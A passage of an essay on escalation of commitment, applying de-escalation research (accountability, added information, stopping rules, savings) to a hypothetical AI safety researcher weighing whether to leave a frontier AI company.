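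A safety researcher's most important value may be preventing an AI catastrophe, which is also why she took the job. If the explanation behind the third experiment is right, thinking about that value could make the possibility of failure hurt more. She might do better to write for ten minutes about her family or her music before reviewing her job.

Molden and Hui (2011) reported in *Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment* that people were less committed to failing investments when encouraged to think about growth and what they could gain instead of what they needed to protect. They were looking for an alternative to outside oversight and divided responsibility, which they say use a lot of resources and have other drawbacks. But Barsky and Zyphur (2016), in *Disentangling sunk-costs and completion proximity*, argue that people focused on gains and people focused on security have different motives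 for escalating. An employee who thinks about what she could gain may find another job more attractive, or she may become more determined to finish her current project.

### Judging the process and adding information

Someone judged on results has a reason to keep a failing project alive, since it might still recover, but someone judged on how carefully she decided can stop without admitting a mistake. Simonson and Staw found that people reinvested less if they expected others to evaluate their decision process, and more if they expected others to evaluate how well their original investment had turned out.

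Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) tried to repeat this in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*. They kept the materials and procedures as close to the original as possible but did not find the same effects. In a second experiment, they made people feel even more accountable. FORRT's entry *Deescalation strategies* records the replication as a failure.

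A company might still have good reasons to judge staff on how they decide, but it shouldn't count on this to reduce escalation. The replication concerned accountability, so it doesn't directly undermine the results for minimum targets or reduced threat. But those results come from the same 1992 study and would be more convincing if someone replicated them.

Giving people more information has produced mixed results. Pala and colleagues had students support a discounting strategy for a supermarket chain and then told them it was doing badly. Students who got no help invested an average of €624,000 out of a possible €1 million. Those who got a list of important business factors invested €489,000, and those who got a diagram of how the factors affected one another invested €433,000. Only the difference between the diagram and no help was statistically significant. The analysis covered 116 of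 the 168 students, and none saw the strategy succeed, so the diagram may have made them more cautious without improving their judgment.

Pala and colleagues also cite experiments from 1986 in which people invested less in a failing course after learning about alternatives. They point out that participants in such studies did not try to find this information themselves. An employee could schedule a conversation with another employer once a year, whether or not she wants to leave, so that she has a real alternative to compare with her job. The evidence for appointing a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the plan, is only marginal.

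### Rules an employee could use

Career advice for AI staff allows for quitting but is less precise about when to do it. 80,000 Hours tells people considering a job at a frontier company to be vigilant and "actually be willing to leave" if they conclude that the work is harmful. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) says that people who join such a company hoping to influence it are deluded and should quit.

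A commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad* suggested two precautions for people who take these jobs anyway. They could plan how to check, as objectively as possible, whether the company is influencing them, and live well below their salary, saving most of the rest. The commenter didn't say what the check would look like. Joe Carlsmith's condition about his public writing is more precise, because he and his readers can check it.

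| Practice | What experiments have tested | What is extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| A dated note of expected influence | Minimum targets for an investment | That targets work for a job |
| A stopping rule shown to an outsider | Predetermined rules, which did better than self-written ones | That showing someone a self-written rule makes it firmer |
| A plan to review the job after specified bad news | If-then plans in role-plays and games | That the plan still works months later |
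| A yearly review by someone with no stake | A new decision-maker, with mixed results | That advice is enough |
| Savings that make leaving possible | Nothing | All of it |

Suppose the researcher writes in December 2026 that she expects Anthropic to do at least one of two things within a year: change a release plan because her team objected, or adopt a testing proposal she has been working on. She writes down how likely she thinks this is if she has real influence and if she has none. She also lists what won't count, such as praise from a manager or an invitation to a meeting. She gives the note to a former colleague at a university, who agrees to ask about it the following December.

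She can tell him whether the condition was met without revealing confidential details such as the release plan, although he then has to take her word for it. If even a yes or no would reveal too much, she needs a condition based on public events.

Unlike the other practices, which correct a bias, savings make leaving easier to afford. A staff member with savings is less likely to need the job, whatever she concludes about her influence, though she may still need it for a work visa. Savings may also help her think more clearly, but none of these experiments tested that.

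### When the rule is wrong

A strict rule can force someone out of a good job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee with influence has a 60% chance each year of seeing at least one of the events in her note, an employee without influence has a 10% chance, and the years are independent.

| Rule | Influential employees who wrongly leave | Employees without influence who wrongly stay |
|---|---|---|
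| Leave after one year with no event | 40% | 10% |
| Leave after two years with no event | 16% | 19% |

In the earlier example, the researcher began 60% confident in her influence and should leave if her confidence falls below one in three. A year with no event lowers it to 40%, so a one-year deadline would make her leave too soon. A second such year lowers it to 23%, and then she should leave. The best deadline depends on her estimates, so she should work those out first.

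A sensible rule can also give the wrong result when circumstances change. If Anthropic's pause in releasing new models lasts, her team may have no release to object to. Under a rule based on releases, that would count against the company even though it was doing what many safety staff wanted. She should be free to change the rule in that case.

If she can change her rule for leaving whenever she likes, it won't restrain her. Anthropic's pause pledge had the same weakness. She could agree with her former colleague that she may change the rule only before she knows whether she has met it, and that she will keep the old version and write down why she changed it. If something unforeseen happens after that, he could decide whether it justifies staying. This borrows from the experiments with predetermined rules and new decision-makers, but those experiments didn't test the combination.

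She could also make the rule trigger a review instead of a resignation, like the plan to think in Henderson's experiment. But she might then decide at every review to wait another year. To prevent that, she could make leaving the default and start looking for another job after a missed target unless the review turns up new evidence for staying.

People can de-escalate without leaving. *Cutting Your Losses*, in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, counts significantly changing a project as de-escalation, as well as abandoning it. After one bad year, the researcher could stop recommending Anthropic to her friends, or move to a team whose work would be useful even if managers never took her advice.
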